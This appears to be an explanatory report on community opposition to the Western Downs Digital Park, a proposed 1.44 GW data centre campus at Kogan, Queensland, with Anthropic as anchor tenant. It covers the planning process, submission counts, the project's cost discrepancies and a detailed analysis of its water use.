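# Community opposition to the Western Downs Digital Park, Australia's largest proposed data centre

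## The project and the permissions it needs

The Western Downs Digital Park is a data centre campus that Zerra DC, a developer based in Singapore, wants to build at Kogan in rural Queensland, Australia. Kogan is about 37 kilometres north-west of the town of Dalby and 250 kilometres north-west of Brisbane, the state capital. The campus would have four data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), with a combined IT load of 1.44 gigawatts (GW). IT load is the power the computers can draw, excluding cooling and electrical losses. The first announced tenant is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models.

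The project has no planning permission yet. Zerra DC applied to Western Downs Regional Council in August 2026, and the public sent in almost 600 written comments, most of them hostile. On 27 November, the Queensland government ordered the council to put off its decision for 60 business days. Press reports have got some basic facts wrong, including the project's price and Anthropic's role.

### The site and the buildings

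The site covers 725.5 hectares at 1933 Dalby-Kogan Road. Wambo Cattle Company owns it and has consented to the application, according to w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026), a trade-press account of the planning documents. The company runs a feedlot there, where cattle are fattened on grain in pens, and reports differ on what would happen to it. Craze (2026), in *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West*, wrote that the campus would replace the 24,000-head feedlot. Whiteman (2026), in *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust*, visited with the mayor, Andrew Smith, and placed the data centre site behind a feedlot holding 16,000 cattle. The two figures may be compatible, since a feedlot is not always full. It is unclear from these accounts whether the feedlot would stay, which affects how much farming the project would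 displace.

The site includes a cattle yard but lies within the Kogan East Special Industry Area, which the planning documents describe as a place for heavy industry that has to be kept apart from homes and other sensitive uses. Three gas-fired power stations (Braemar, Braemar 2 and Darling Downs) are nearby, and a fourth, Daandine, is about 1.6 kilometres away. Craze also lists the coal-fired Kogan Creek station as a neighbour. The Braemar substation, a major junction of the high-voltage grid, is about 600 metres to the south, and a 275-kilovolt line already crosses the western part of the property. Zerra DC chose the location partly for these connections. It plans to draw power in phases from nearby generators and the grid.

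Each of the four buildings would have an IT load of 360 megawatts (MW) and be built as a separate stage. Oladimeji (2026), in *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia*, describes the first stage as one data centre of 36,000 square metres with a battery-backed power system and a substation rated at 540 megavolt-amperes, roughly what such a building might need with a margin. Buildings 1B, 2A and 2B would follow. The whole campus would take four to six years to build. The application also covers a temporary village for up to 1,500 construction workers and a concrete batching plant.

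The published figures for the campus's floorspace and power capacity are inconsistent. Four buildings of 36,000 square metres each total 144,000 square metres, but w.media reports about 195,000 square metres of data centre floorspace. The power figures differ more. The main planning, economic and transport documents describe four buildings and 1.44 GW, while an infrastructure report by the engineering firm HDR, filed with the same application, describes an electrical design for six buildings and 2.16 GW. w.media asked Urbis, the planning consultancy working on the application, whether the higher figure meant a later expansion or a mistake. The transport assessment is the clearest guide for the council's decision, because it explicitly gives the proposed development's ultimate capacity as 1,440 MW. However, several news reports of the Anthropic deal used 2.16 GW as the size of the campus.

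### The companies, and what Anthropic signed

Zerra DC lodged the application through a project company, WDDP Pty Ltd. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter article drawing on the official registers, names two partners in developing the campus: Macquarie Capital, an investment arm of the Australian financial group Macquarie, and Australian Data Centres, a company backed by the property group Dexus. Dexus issued a market disclosure about Australian Data Centres and the project on 16 September 2026, the day the Anthropic deal became public.

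Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, broke that news in the state parliament. He said Anthropic had that day signed "an historic agreement for their first Australian data centre", according to *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026), a Reuters story in Dunya News. Reuters could not immediately reach Anthropic for comment. The agreement is a lease under which Anthropic would rent space in the campus and run its own computing there, while Zerra DC and its partners would develop the site.

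The lease also covers less than the headlines about a giant Anthropic data centre imply. Sean reports that Anthropic signed for stage one and hopes to start using it in 2027. If "stage" means the same in the lease as in the application, that is one 360 MW building, and the other three buildings have no announced tenant. Anthropic may want more. w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* earlier described a tender for almost exactly the capacity of the full campus. But a reported tender is not a commitment, and this one did not name the site as the location for all of that capacity.

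The lease was also not final when Anthropic signed it. In late November, Sean still listed its conditions as yet to be met. Regardless of the lease, the building cannot lawfully go ahead without planning permission. With the freeze running into 2027, opening that year looks difficult.

According to a Reuters source cited in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* (Kanchwala, 2026), Anthropic would use the centre for inference (running finished models to answer users' requests), not for training new models. Reuters also reported that Zerra DC was expected to buy renewable power under long-term contracts and pay for its own grid connection. Anthropic had already promised more generally, in a memorandum of understanding with the Australian Government, to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres.

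Anthropic is a tenant in the project, though some reports call it a joint-venture partner. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026) uses the more exact term "anchor tenant", meaning the large first customer whose rent helps a developer to raise money. A different deal may have contributed to the confusion over Anthropic's role. In August Macquarie (2026) announced a partnership between its asset management business, Anthropic and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, to build data centres for Anthropic to lease. That platform, Theseus Infrastructure, was to begin in the United States, and the part of Macquarie that announced it is not the one involved at Kogan.

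### What it would cost, and whether it is the largest

The project's cost is usually given as A$32 billion. AAP's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026) gave it as "$32 million", which is wrong by a factor of a thousand. It is harder to explain why the economic assessment in the application puts the construction cost at A$14.5 billion, less than half the usual figure.

Tax explains only a little of the gap. Australia's goods and services tax is 10%, so A$14.5 billion becomes A$15.95 billion with tax included. The unrounded headline figure, which Craze reports, is A$31.9 billion, exactly twice that amount. Neither Craze nor w.media explains the doubling. Oladimeji gives the figure of more than A$31 billion for the campus "when fully developed", which might suggest a bigger project than the four buildings, but at the same cost per building the six-building design would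 come to about A$24 billion with tax. The higher figure may instead include the computers, which construction estimates often leave out, but it would be quite a coincidence if they cost exactly as much as the buildings. The higher figure looks more like a multiple of the lower one than an independent estimate.

So A$14.5 billion is the better figure for what the developer has asked the council to approve, and A$32 billion is best read as a headline figure whose basis nobody has explained. Using the larger figure more than doubles the claimed investment in the region, which matters when people weigh the project's benefits.

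The description "Australia's largest" began with the proponents, who say in the application that the project would establish the country's largest data centre campus. They have a good case on planned computing power. Craze compares the project's 1.44 GW with AirTrunk's SYD3 campus in western Sydney, which its promoters billed in 2021 as the largest in the Asia-Pacific region outside China. SYD3 was planned at a little over 320 MW, so the Kogan campus would be about four and a half times as large.

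Other projects have been described in similar terms. NSW Government's *Southern Hemisphere’s biggest data centre gets the green light* refers to an approved A$3.1 billion centre at Marsden Park in Sydney; even the lower Kogan estimate is more than four times that sum. A closer contender is Project Meridien in the remote north of Western Australia, the subject of ABC's *Australia's Biggest AI Factory Planned for Remote WA* (2026). Its backers describe a "gigawatt-scale" centre costing billions, which is too vague to compare with the 1.44 GW proposed for Western Downs. The evidence supports calling the Western Downs Digital Park Australia's largest proposed data centre by stated IT load, but only among projects that have published a firm number.

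### How the permissions work

Queensland has no special planning route for data centres. The law firm Gadens explained in August 2026 that developers have to use the general system under the state's Planning Act 2016, treating a data centre as a type of land use that the local planning scheme already defines. WDDP applied for a "material change of use", which means using land for a substantially different purpose, and described the data centres as "research and technology industry".

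That system has two tracks. Under code assessment, the decision-maker only checks a proposal against written rules, and the public has no say. Under impact assessment, the developer's plans go on public notice, anyone may send in a submission, and the decision-maker may consider any relevant matter. The Kogan application is under impact assessment, and the council will decide it. Councillors must consider the submissions, but a large number of objections does not oblige them to refuse. Sean cites the mayor as saying that they have no deadline.

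Anyone who made a "properly made" submission, which mostly means a valid one lodged in time, can appeal against the council's decision in Queensland's Planning and Environment Court. Gadens notes that such a person need not show any specific harm. The developer can also appeal. This project has many possible appellants, as EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026) counts 598 submissions in all. A council approval could therefore lead to a court case rather than end the dispute. Judges can separately review whether officials followed the law and a fair procedure.

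The project also went through a federal check under the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act (EPBC Act), Australia's national environment law. Under the Act, a developer refers its project to the National Environmental Protection Agency, which decides whether it is likely to do significant harm to things the Act protects, such as threatened species and listed wetlands. If so, the project is a "controlled action" and needs a full federal assessment. On 25 November, 58 days after the referral, the agency decided that this project was not a controlled action, which ended the federal process. That decision covers only the things the Act protects and does not replace the council's judgement on roads, noise or housing.

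More federal rules may follow. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in August that his government would seek laws that set minimum standards for data centres' water and energy use and steer the centres away from homes, schools and prime farmland.

The state government can also intervene. If a planning decision involves a state interest, broadly an economic or environmental interest of Queensland as a whole, the planning minister may direct the decision-maker to wait or to decide by a certain date. The minister may also "call in" the application and decide it in place of the original decision-maker.

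The current minister, Jarrod Bleijie, who is also deputy premier, used all of these powers on wind farms in 2025. In January, his *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016* (Bleijie 2025) barred the state's planning official from deciding several applications for four months, and noted that he might call them in or issue a further direction meanwhile. Pinsent Masons (2025), a law firm, identifies them as the Bungaban, Wongalee and Theodore wind farms. In March Bleijie lifted the pause on Bungaban and gave the official 20 business days to decide; the state's assessment agency then approved it. *Decision Notice* records that Bleijie called in the application for another wind farm, Moonlight Range, on 8 April 2025. The November 2026 freeze works like the January pause, except that it binds an elected council. Bungaban's approval shows that a pause need not end in refusal.

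The project cannot use Queensland's faster approval route for "state strategic projects". Parliament created this category in 2026, and it gives ministers more influence over approvals and can remove appeals by objectors. The law firm Allens (2026) reports that amendments to the bill exclude any data centre run for a commercial purpose, and quotes Bleijie as saying that the ban would hold while the government "develops the right settings" for such projects. Gadens, another law firm, had found nothing to exclude data centres in the bill the government introduced in June. So Zerra DC applied under the state's planning rules for data centres in the same month that the state decided those rules were unfinished.

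### Dates in 2026

- **16 August:** Western Downs Regional Council receives the development application.
- **16 September:** Anthropic signs its lease for stage one, and the premier announces the deal in parliament.
- **28 September:** The federal environmental referral begins.
- **11 November:** Public notification closes, ending the period for submissions.
- **25 November:** The federal regulator decides that the project is not a controlled action.
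- **27 November:** The Queensland government orders the council not to decide the application for 60 business days.

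## Who objected, and how many

Western Downs Regional Council received 598 submissions on the project, and 595 of them opposed it or asked for a delay. The figures come from a document filed on behalf of Zerra DC, which had no reason to exaggerate the opposition, but they don't separate people who want the project refused from those who wanted a delay. The count is good evidence of strong opposition, but it is much weaker evidence of what people in the Western Downs think, because most of the people who wrote in live a long way from Kogan.

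### What the groups want

Most of the campaign groups that have stated a demand want a pause until Australia has laws for data centres. Angela Prenzler, spokesperson for the local group Western Downs Says Pause, complained of "no current specific legislation at any level of government" to prevent or limit the project's impacts, AAP reported. No law deals specifically with data centres, but general planning and environmental law still applies to the project.

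Greenpeace Australia Pacific makes a similar demand for the whole country. Howland (2026), in *Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval*, quotes its head of climate and energy, Joe Rafalowicz, who wants no new approvals or construction of AI data centres until national safeguards exist. The climate campaign group 350 Australia asks the prime minister for the same thing in a petition, *Demand a National Moratorium on Data Centres*, and puts consent first in its list of the laws it wants. Protesters at a Sydney rally on 5 December also called for a nationwide pause, according to AAP's *Community demands moratorium on data centre approvals* (2026). These campaigns oppose data centres in general, but a halt to new approvals would also stop the Kogan project.

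Liza Balmain, a farmer, speaks for Save our Darling Downs. (The Darling Downs is the farming region west of Brisbane that includes Dalby.) In AAP's *Boom or bust?* (2026), published just after the Anthropic announcement, she said nobody had explained exactly where the project's water would come from or how it would get its power. She said people were relying on "assurances from the premier and the council". Zerra DC could answer much of this without any new law by publishing firm supply agreements, though Western Downs Says Pause would presumably still want legislation.

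The Climate Council, an advocacy group, criticised the project for its electricity use and emissions. Its statement, as AAP reported it, included no specific demand about the planning application.

None of these groups has called outright for the council to refuse the project, at least in the statements that AAP and Howland quote. Some may still want that. Rafalowicz called AI data centres "monstrosities", which suggests that better regulations would not be enough. A long enough pause could also have much the same effect as a refusal, since Anthropic hopes to start using the first stage in 2027. But the distinction matters because good laws might win over people who want a pause, but not people who want no data centre at Kogan.

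Reuters describes the 595 submissions as opposing the project or seeking a delay until the developers "cleared certain environmental hurdles". It does not list the hurdles, and how many submissions took each view is unknown. The federal environmental check was under way for most of the time when people were writing. If that was one of the hurdles, the project has now cleared it, though without the full assessment that many objectors probably wanted.

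Reuters does not name anyone who made a submission, so it is unclear how many submissions came from members of these groups, or whether farm bodies, immediate neighbours or Traditional Owners (Aboriginal people with customary ties to the land) made any.

### Two different counts

Howland gives a different count, with 625 of 627 submissions objecting or seeking delays. She does not give a source. Her article appeared a week after the Reuters story, so the council probably accepted more submissions after Zerra DC's consultants did their count.

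That cannot be the whole explanation, because Howland's total is 29 higher but her number of objections is 30 higher, so at least one submission must have changed category. The figures would match if all 29 extra submissions were objections and someone also counted the single neutral one as an objection, leaving the same two supporters. This is only a guess, and late, duplicate or invalid submissions could also have changed the total.

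| Count | Total | Objecting or seeking delay | Others | Share objecting or seeking delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer's filing, via Reuters and EconoTimes | 598 | 595 | 3 | 99.5% |
| Howland | 627 | 625 | 2 | 99.7% |

Which count is used doesn't affect any argument about the project, but 598 is better to use because its origin is known.

### Where the writers live

About a third of the submissions, or roughly 200, came from people living within 200 kilometres of the site. A circle of that radius covers about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England. It excludes Brisbane but includes Toowoomba, a city much larger than Dalby. The number of submissions from the Western Downs itself could therefore be far below 200, and the figures are not enough to support Reuters' headline that the project is "overwhelmingly opposed by residents".

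Only three of the 598 submissions were favourable or neutral. Even if all three came from inside the circle, about 98% of the submissions from there still opposed the project or asked for a delay, so the figures do not support the idea that outsiders created the appearance of local opposition. Distant objectors made the total about three times as large but hardly changed the balance of opinion among those who wrote.

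Distance also matters more for some concerns than for others. According to Reuters, people worried mainly about how much water and power the campus would use, what it would do to electricity bills, how noisy it would be, whether construction trucks would wreck the roads, and whether housing would become scarcer. Someone in Brisbane will not hear the cooling equipment or compete for a rental house in Dalby, but can still have a direct interest in the decision because such a large new user of electricity could affect prices well beyond the Western Downs.

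### Why the objections came when they did

Nearly all the submissions arrived after Anthropic's involvement became public. According to the log of public comments, the project had received five objections in a month before it named its tenant on 15 September (Reuters' date; other accounts give the 16th). The other 593 came by 11 November, about ten a day.

The premier's announcement of the deal in parliament made the project better known. Before that, w.media had covered the plans in August and Craze on 3 September, but both were writing for industry readers. Within two days of the announcement, a national news agency was quoting worried farmers. This publicity very likely increased the number of submissions.

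Public notification could have produced a similar jump without Anthropic, because few people write to a council about a development before the developer has to advertise it. Reuters reports when the notification period closed but not when it opened. It probably opened some weeks after the council received the application in mid-August, because councils usually check an application and may ask for more information first. If so, the five objections in the first month may be a poor measure of how people felt.

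Opposition to data centres was also growing across Australia. Reuters reports that in September the property company Goodman Group dropped a Sydney data centre worth roughly A$1.2 billion after a public backlash. The data centre company NextDC delayed a project in Melbourne after residents raised concerns about its energy use. Campaigners elsewhere soon cited such cases as proof that objecting could work.

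A daily count of submissions would help to separate these explanations. A surge in the week after 15 September would suggest that the Anthropic announcement prompted them. A rise when the notices went up, or a cluster just before the deadline, would suggest that public notification did. An average of ten a day fits all of these patterns.

The concerns Reuters lists would apply to a data centre of this size with any tenant, which suggests that Anthropic was not the main grievance. Anthropic's name probably mattered mostly because it made many more people aware of the project.

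### The petition

A petition against the project had gathered almost 25,000 signatures by 1 December, AAP reported. People had been signing since August, so organised opposition began before the public knew of Anthropic's involvement. This is another reason not to treat the five early submissions as a measure of opposition at the time.

AAP describes the petition as "opposing the data centre" but does not give its exact wording or say where it is hosted or where the signers live. The host matters because the Queensland Parliament's own petitions are open only to residents of the state, while commercial petition websites accept signatures from almost anywhere.

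Most of the signers probably live outside the Western Downs. Cameron (2025), a Dalby resident, petitioned parliament about a cultural and tourism centre that the council planned to build in a Dalby park. In the petition, *Compel Western Downs Regional Council to ask residents whether Thomas Jack Park should host large buildings*, she wrote that 747 people, or 2% of the population, had answered a council survey on the plan. That implies a population of about 37,000, so two in three people in the region, including children, would have had to sign for all the data centre signatures to be local. Cameron's petition gathered 338 signatures, and an earlier one to the council about the same park had 1,122.

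Plenty of people elsewhere in Australia could have signed the petition. Campaigners against a data centre at Clyde North in Victoria counted 197,000 signatures on petitions against data centres across Australia, including more than 34,000 in Victoria, in *Statewide Rally against AI Data centres November 14th, 1pm State Library!*. Some people may have signed several petitions, so the number of people is probably lower. Still, a petition with 25,000 signatures would be plausible as part of a national movement of that size, but extraordinary as a purely local one.

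### What the numbers show about local opinion

The submissions and signatures come from people who chose to send them. They cannot show what proportion of residents oppose the project.

The planning process also gives opponents more reason to write than it gives supporters. A valid submission carries a right of appeal, which is valuable to someone who fears an approval. A resident who would like a job at the data centre has much less use for that right and may assume that the developer will make the case for the project. Only two people wrote in support, but this does not mean that the project has almost no local supporters.

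The most prominent local supporter is the mayor, Andrew Smith. In September he told AAP that the promised permanent jobs would be "massive, for our region", but stressed that the project still needed approval and that the council could not base its decision on the number of jobs. The consent of the landowner, Wambo Cattle Company, is weaker evidence of local support because the company has an obvious interest in the project.

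Even if a different resident of the Western Downs wrote each of the roughly 200 nearer submissions, only about 0.5% of the population would have made one. Far more people, 747, answered the survey about the park, but answering a survey takes less effort than explaining an objection to a planning application. Nearly everyone in the region made no submission. They may have supported the park, been indifferent, lacked time or believed that writing would change nothing.

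A poll of randomly chosen residents would be much better evidence than the submissions. For a rough comparison, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *To Avoid US-Style AI Backlash, Australian Data Centres Need Collective Sovereignty* cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. If opinion in the Western Downs were similar, a clear majority would oppose the project, but a substantial minority who hardly appear in the submissions would not. The American figure may not apply to a region that already has several power stations and a large gas industry.

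The content of the submissions matters more to the council's decision than their number. One submission with good evidence about a water bore or a dangerous intersection could help councillors more than a hundred short statements of opposition.

### Distrust and the gas industry

Whiteman visited Dalby for CNN in October, and her report's headline refers to "a deep well of distrust". Some of the distrust concerns the politicians who support the project. Balmain's complaint about "assurances" was aimed at the premier and the council as well as the companies. The council is in an awkward position because its mayor has publicly welcomed the project's benefits, but it must judge the application impartially.

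The dispute over the park shows that some Dalby residents already distrusted the council. Cameron accused it of ignoring the 1,122 signatures and going ahead without clear public consent. This is one side's account, and the council had at least carried out a survey. But someone who believed the council had ignored residents over a building in a park would have little reason to trust it with one of the country's largest industrial projects.

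The region's history with coal seam gas may be another source of distrust. Companies usually extract this gas, which is methane trapped in underground coal, by pumping water out of the seams, a sensitive practice where farmers depend on bores. In a submission to the state government about releasing land for gas development, Western Downs Regional Council raised problems with how the industry deals with communities. It asked for more collaboration with landholders and stronger early engagement with the community, and did not want local councils to bear the burden of providing that engagement.

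Western Downs Regional Council wanted earlier and better consultation even though it promotes energy projects. It has trademarked the name "The Energy Capital of Queensland" for the region, according to its *Major Developments in the Western Downs*. Residents with less to gain from those projects may well have wanted the same consultation.

Gas companies drill wells across many farms, while the data centre would occupy one property whose owner has agreed to it, so farmers who resented having wells on their own land would not face the same problem at Kogan. Concerns about groundwater, and about whether companies and governments keep their promises, apply more readily to the data centre. The gas industry is a plausible reason for some of the local distrust, but the submission figures do not show how many objectors had it in mind.

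The project would also be very large even for this region. The council's 2024 list of major projects in the pipeline totalled just over A$7.5 billion. Zerra DC's proposal, at the lower estimate of A$14.5 billion, would cost nearly twice as much as all of those projects combined. Residents used to power stations and gas wells could reasonably see it as something new.

### The developer's reply

The filing made on Zerra DC's behalf accepts that many submissions "raise reasonable matters" about water, power, noise, roads, housing and the scale of the project. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the submissions showed people wanted "a greater say in how the project develops". Zerra DC was expanding its community engagement and planned to report the changes the public demanded. Anthropic declined to comment on the submissions.

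Zerra DC's reply is conciliatory but commits it to very little. The company could report what people asked for without changing the project, and Reuters mentions no specific change it has agreed to make. The council also gave a warning in its coal seam gas submission that is relevant to any new consultation. It said online information does not work well for people in areas with poor internet coverage. Some of the residents closest to rural projects may be among the hardest to reach online.

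The offer also came after public notification had closed. New consultation could still improve the project, but taking part would not by itself give residents a right to appeal.

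## Water use and drought

Liza Balmain of Save our Darling Downs asked where the project's water would come from, with the last drought in mind. She told AAP in September that good seasons since 2019 had made people complacent, just as an El Niño was taking hold (a warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to bring dry weather to eastern Australia). She thought people would be more willing "to put the brakes on" if they were still in that drought. She also expected the project to bring more people to the region, who would need water too.

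Conditions were already dry by late October, when Whiteman drove to the site with the mayor in the first rain for months. An El Niño usually lasts about a year, so this one may end before any data centre opens at Kogan. But the campus would run for decades and face other droughts.

According to the application, the planned cooling system would consume very little water, so there is much less reason to worry about the years when the data centres are running. Construction is a greater concern because, at its peak, it would use about eight times as much water a day. Press accounts of the application do not name a source for that water.

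### How the cooling would work

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a building with an IT load of 360 MW must remove about 360 MW of heat, day and night.

Evaporating water is an energy-efficient way to remove heat. Each litre that evaporates carries off roughly 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, but the operator has to replace that water. Removing all the heat from one Kogan building by evaporation would take about 13 ML a day. Four buildings would need 52 ML, nearly 12 times what Dalby's water system produces on an average day.

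Zerra DC plans instead to use closed loops of liquid cooled by outdoor air. In a typical system, pumps push the liquid past the computers, where it picks up heat, and then through outdoor coils, where fans blow air across them to remove the heat, as in a car radiator. On hot days, refrigeration units can cool the liquid further. The liquid recirculates, so once the loop is full, the operator only has to top it up after leaks and occasionally replace the liquid.

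The engineering firm GHD explains in *Water considerations for data centre development* that the cooling method largely determines how much water a data centre needs. The drawback of fans and refrigeration units is that they need more electricity, especially in hot weather.

It therefore matters whether the campus would use air cooling all the time. Craze quotes Zerra DC's website as promising "100 per cent air-cooled technology", but w.media describes the approach in the planning documents as "primarily" air-cooled. Some operators evaporate water only in the hottest weather. Microsoft (2025), for example, reports that its existing Australian data centres use water for cooling less than 5% of the year.

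If one building at Kogan relied wholly on evaporation for 1% of the year (less than four days), it would use about 47 ML, eight times its stated use for the whole year. The stated figure can be right only if the buildings use almost no evaporative cooling, even during a heatwave.

### How much water the project needs

Construction needs the most water per day. The infrastructure assessment in the application puts peak demand at 322 kL a day, and dust suppression and other construction work could take another 200 kL. Filling and flushing the cooling loops then takes a one-off 26.9 ML per building. The application estimates that water use will be 16.5 kL a day after that.

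Reports differ on whether the 16.5 kL is for one building or the whole campus. Craze applies it to the whole centre, but w.media, citing the infrastructure assessment, applies it to "a single completed data centre building", as does Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus*. Craze also gives 26.9 ML as the fill for the whole centre, so she probably left out "per building" from both figures.

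The number of workers also supports the per-building reading. The application forecasts about 1,400 permanent jobs on site, or 350 per building. If the 16.5 kL is for one building, each worker would have 47 litres a day, which is reasonable for toilets, taps and showers. If it is for the whole campus, each worker would have only 12 litres, about enough to flush a toilet twice.

A similar project in Sydney also suggests that the per-building reading is right. AirTrunk's proposed 1.2 GW campus at Kemps Creek would use an estimated 22.4 ML of water a year, according to Information Age's *Concern over Australia’s most power-hungry data centre*. That is about 19 ML per gigawatt. The Kogan campus would use about 17 ML per gigawatt on the per-building reading, but only 4 ML on the other.

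At 16.5 kL a day each, four buildings would use about 66 kL a day, or 24 ML a year. w.media gives one building's annual use as 4.8 ML, but 16.5 kL a day comes to 6.0 ML a year. The engineers may have assumed that average use would be 80% of the daily figure, which would explain the difference. The higher figure is safer for planning.

| Water use | Amount | Compared with Dalby's drinking water production |
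|---|---:|---:|
| Construction, at peak | 522 kL a day | 12% of an average day |
| Filling and flushing, one building | 26.9 ML, once | 6 days |
| Filling and flushing, four buildings | 107.6 ML, once each | 24 days |
| Operation, one building | 6.0 ML a year | 0.4% of a year |
| Operation, four buildings | 24 ML a year | 1.5% of a year |

A full year of construction at the peak rate would use about 190 ML, as much as the finished campus would use in eight years. Actual construction use should be lower, since work would not stay at its peak for the whole four to six years. If Zerra DC later built the six-building design that appears in part of the application, it would use about 36 ML a year once running.

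These amounts are far smaller than some figures in the national debate about data centres. AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia* attributes to the Water Services Association of Australia a figure of up to 40 ML a day for some large data centres, which is 600 times the operating figure for Kogan.

But 40 ML a day seems to be what some developers have asked for, rather than what any existing centre uses. A report quoted in techpartner.news' *Calls for efficiency standards for water use in data centres* says data centres often seek 5 to 40 ML a day from Australian water utilities, and calls their current use low. The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world’s largest data centres?* says all of Sydney's data centres together use about 3.5 billion litres a year, which is less than 10 ML a day. The 40 ML figure does not describe the cooling system proposed at Kogan,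 though people who have read that a large data centre uses that much have good reason to be alarmed.

### Dalby's supply

The project would not connect to Dalby's water system. The nearest mains are about 15 kilometres from the site, and the planning documents describe a design meant to avoid using town water. The comparison with Dalby is still useful because it gives a sense of scale and because the town would probably have to supply water to many of the newcomers.

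Western Downs Regional Council reports that Dalby's system served 12,758 people in 2024-25 and produced 1,621 ML of drinking water. Use peaked at 7.8 ML in a day, while the town could treat 10.8 ML a day. The council was highly confident it could meet demand for the next five years. Dalby was under permanent conservation measures all year, without the stricter restrictions councils use when water runs short. However, 2024-25 was a good year, and Balmain was worried about people relying on good years.

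The average home in Dalby used 183 kL over the year, so four working data centres would use about as much water as 130 homes. Balmain's point about population is a strong one, because if only one in ten of the 1,400 permanent jobs brought a new household to Dalby, those 140 homes would use more water than the data centres. The jobs would also support other businesses, whose workers might move to the region too.

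Western Downs Regional Council is already expanding Dalby's water supply. About 77% of the town's water in 2024-25 came from underground. According to the council's *Dalby Water Project*, the town has historically relied on the Condamine Alluvium, a body of groundwater in river sediments, because Loudoun Weir is not reliable enough. The project includes a new treatment plant, a bore into the much deeper Great Artesian Basin and new bores in the alluvium. Its first phase should add 2.2 ML a day, more than 30 times what the four data centres would use.

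Craze reports that the Queensland Government gave the council A$4.17 million for Dalby's water infrastructure earlier in 2026. The council drilled the deep bore in 2023, so the upgrade was not a response to the data centre. The council does not plan to finish the treatment plant until 2028, so if Zerra DC started building in 2027, construction workers could arrive before the extra water is available.

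Worry about water in the Western Downs is not confined to opponents of the data centre. In *New Bulk Water Source*, the council calls for a new bulk supply for industry and communities, and cites a survey in which 62% of businesses reported that water problems had moderate to severe effects on their productivity. The council was arguing for investment, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. Its argument is also compatible with high confidence in Dalby's supply, because a town can have enough drinking water while nearby businesses struggle to get water for new projects.

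### The feedlot

The feedlot's cattle drink far more water than the four data centres would use. Press accounts of the application do not give the feedlot's water use, but a grain-fed animal drinks very roughly 40 litres a day, and more in hot weather. At that rate, the 16,000 cattle Whiteman saw would drink about 640 kL a day, and a full feedlot of 24,000 would drink 960 kL. The data centres would use about as much water as 1,650 cattle.

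If the campus replaced the feedlot, as Craze reports, water use on the site would probably fall by around 90% once construction ended. If the feedlot stayed, the data centres would add 7% to 10% to the feedlot's water use.

Closing the feedlot might not leave more water for other farmers. Wambo Cattle Company could move the herd elsewhere in the district or use the water for something else. Any gain for neighbours would depend on what happened to the company's water rights. Zerra DC could strengthen its case by publishing the feedlot's metered water use and explaining what would happen to those rights.

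### Where the water would come from

Craze reports that the data centres, once running, would preferably use rainwater, supplemented by on-site recycling and an existing dam. This partly answers Balmain's question, and the amounts of water are small enough that the plan is plausible in an ordinary year.

A roof of 36,000 square metres, the reported size of one data centre, would collect 36 kL from each millimetre of rain. Meeting a year's demand would take about 170 millimetres, or 210 if a fifth of the water were lost. Dalby gets roughly 600 millimetres in an average year, so the roofs could supply much more than the buildings need. But if the 36,000 square metres is floorspace on two storeys, the roof would be half as large. The building would then need about 420 millimetres, allowing for the same losses, and would have a much smaller margin in a drought.

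The length of dry spells matters as well as the yearly total. In three months without rain, the campus would use about 6 ML of water, roughly enough to fill two and a half Olympic swimming pools. Zerra DC could store that much, but the tanks or dam would have to be full when the dry spell began.

The dam is a weak backup because it would run low in the same droughts that emptied the rainwater tanks. Recycling wastewater is more dependable, since people keep producing it in dry weather. Recycled water might supply the 5.9 kL a day that each building needs for uses that don't require drinking-quality water. The remaining 10.6 kL would have to be of drinking quality, so Zerra DC would also have to treat any rainwater it used for that.

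Roof rainwater could not supply the cooling loops. Each building would need 26.9 ML before it opened, and collecting that much from its roof would take almost 750 millimetres of rain, more than Dalby gets in an average year. Construction water also has to come from another source, because most of it is needed before any large roofs are built.

The dam, bores or tanker trucks could each supply some of this water. If each tanker carried 30 kL, construction would need about 17 loads a day at its peak, and filling one building's loop would need about 900 loads in total. If the tankers brought town water, filling a loop over two months would use about a tenth of Dalby's average production each day. The town could treat that much extra water on a normal day, but in a drought it might not be able to draw enough from its bores and weir.

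Some of the 26.9 ML would also become wastewater, because flushing washes dirt and debris out of new pipes. The council should ask where the water would come from, where it would go afterwards, and what chemicals it would contain.

### Groundwater and power stations

In AAP's account, Balmain did not mention groundwater or the water that power stations use. Some of the 598 submissions may have raised these issues, and both deserve an answer.

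Groundwater is an obvious fallback for a site with no town supply. Running the data centres would take little water for a large bore, but construction could need nearly eight times as much. The effect on neighbours would depend on which aquifer the bore tapped, how close it was to other bores and how long it was pumped. A promise to avoid town water does not rule out effects on nearby bores, which many farmers care about more than Dalby's mains.

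Generating the project's electricity could easily use more water than the campus itself. Coal and gas stations that boil water to drive turbines often evaporate additional water to cool the steam. Kogan Creek and Darling Downs cool mainly with air, which greatly reduces their water use but doesn't eliminate it. At roughly 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating enough electricity to run 1.44 GW of computers all year would take about 1,260 ML. That is more than 50 times what the four buildings would use directly, and over three-quarters of Dalby's annual water production.

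The true figure could be far lower, because wind and solar farms use almost no water and the computers would not always run at full power. Some of the water use might also occur far from Kogan. But the 24 ML a year covers only water used on site, and air cooling adds to the electricity demand. The project's total effect on water therefore depends on which power stations would supply the project.

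### Holding the developer to its figures

The figure of 16.5 kL a day is an engineer's estimate and does not limit how much water an operator may use. Western Downs Regional Council could make the estimate more dependable by attaching conditions to an approval, such as a cap on water use, a ban on evaporative cooling, and public meter readings.

Reuters reported in *In Australia, a data centre boom is built on vague water plans* (2025) that Sydney authorities had approved data centres without requiring measurable plans to cut water use. The New South Wales government had approved all ten applications it had ruled on since 2021.

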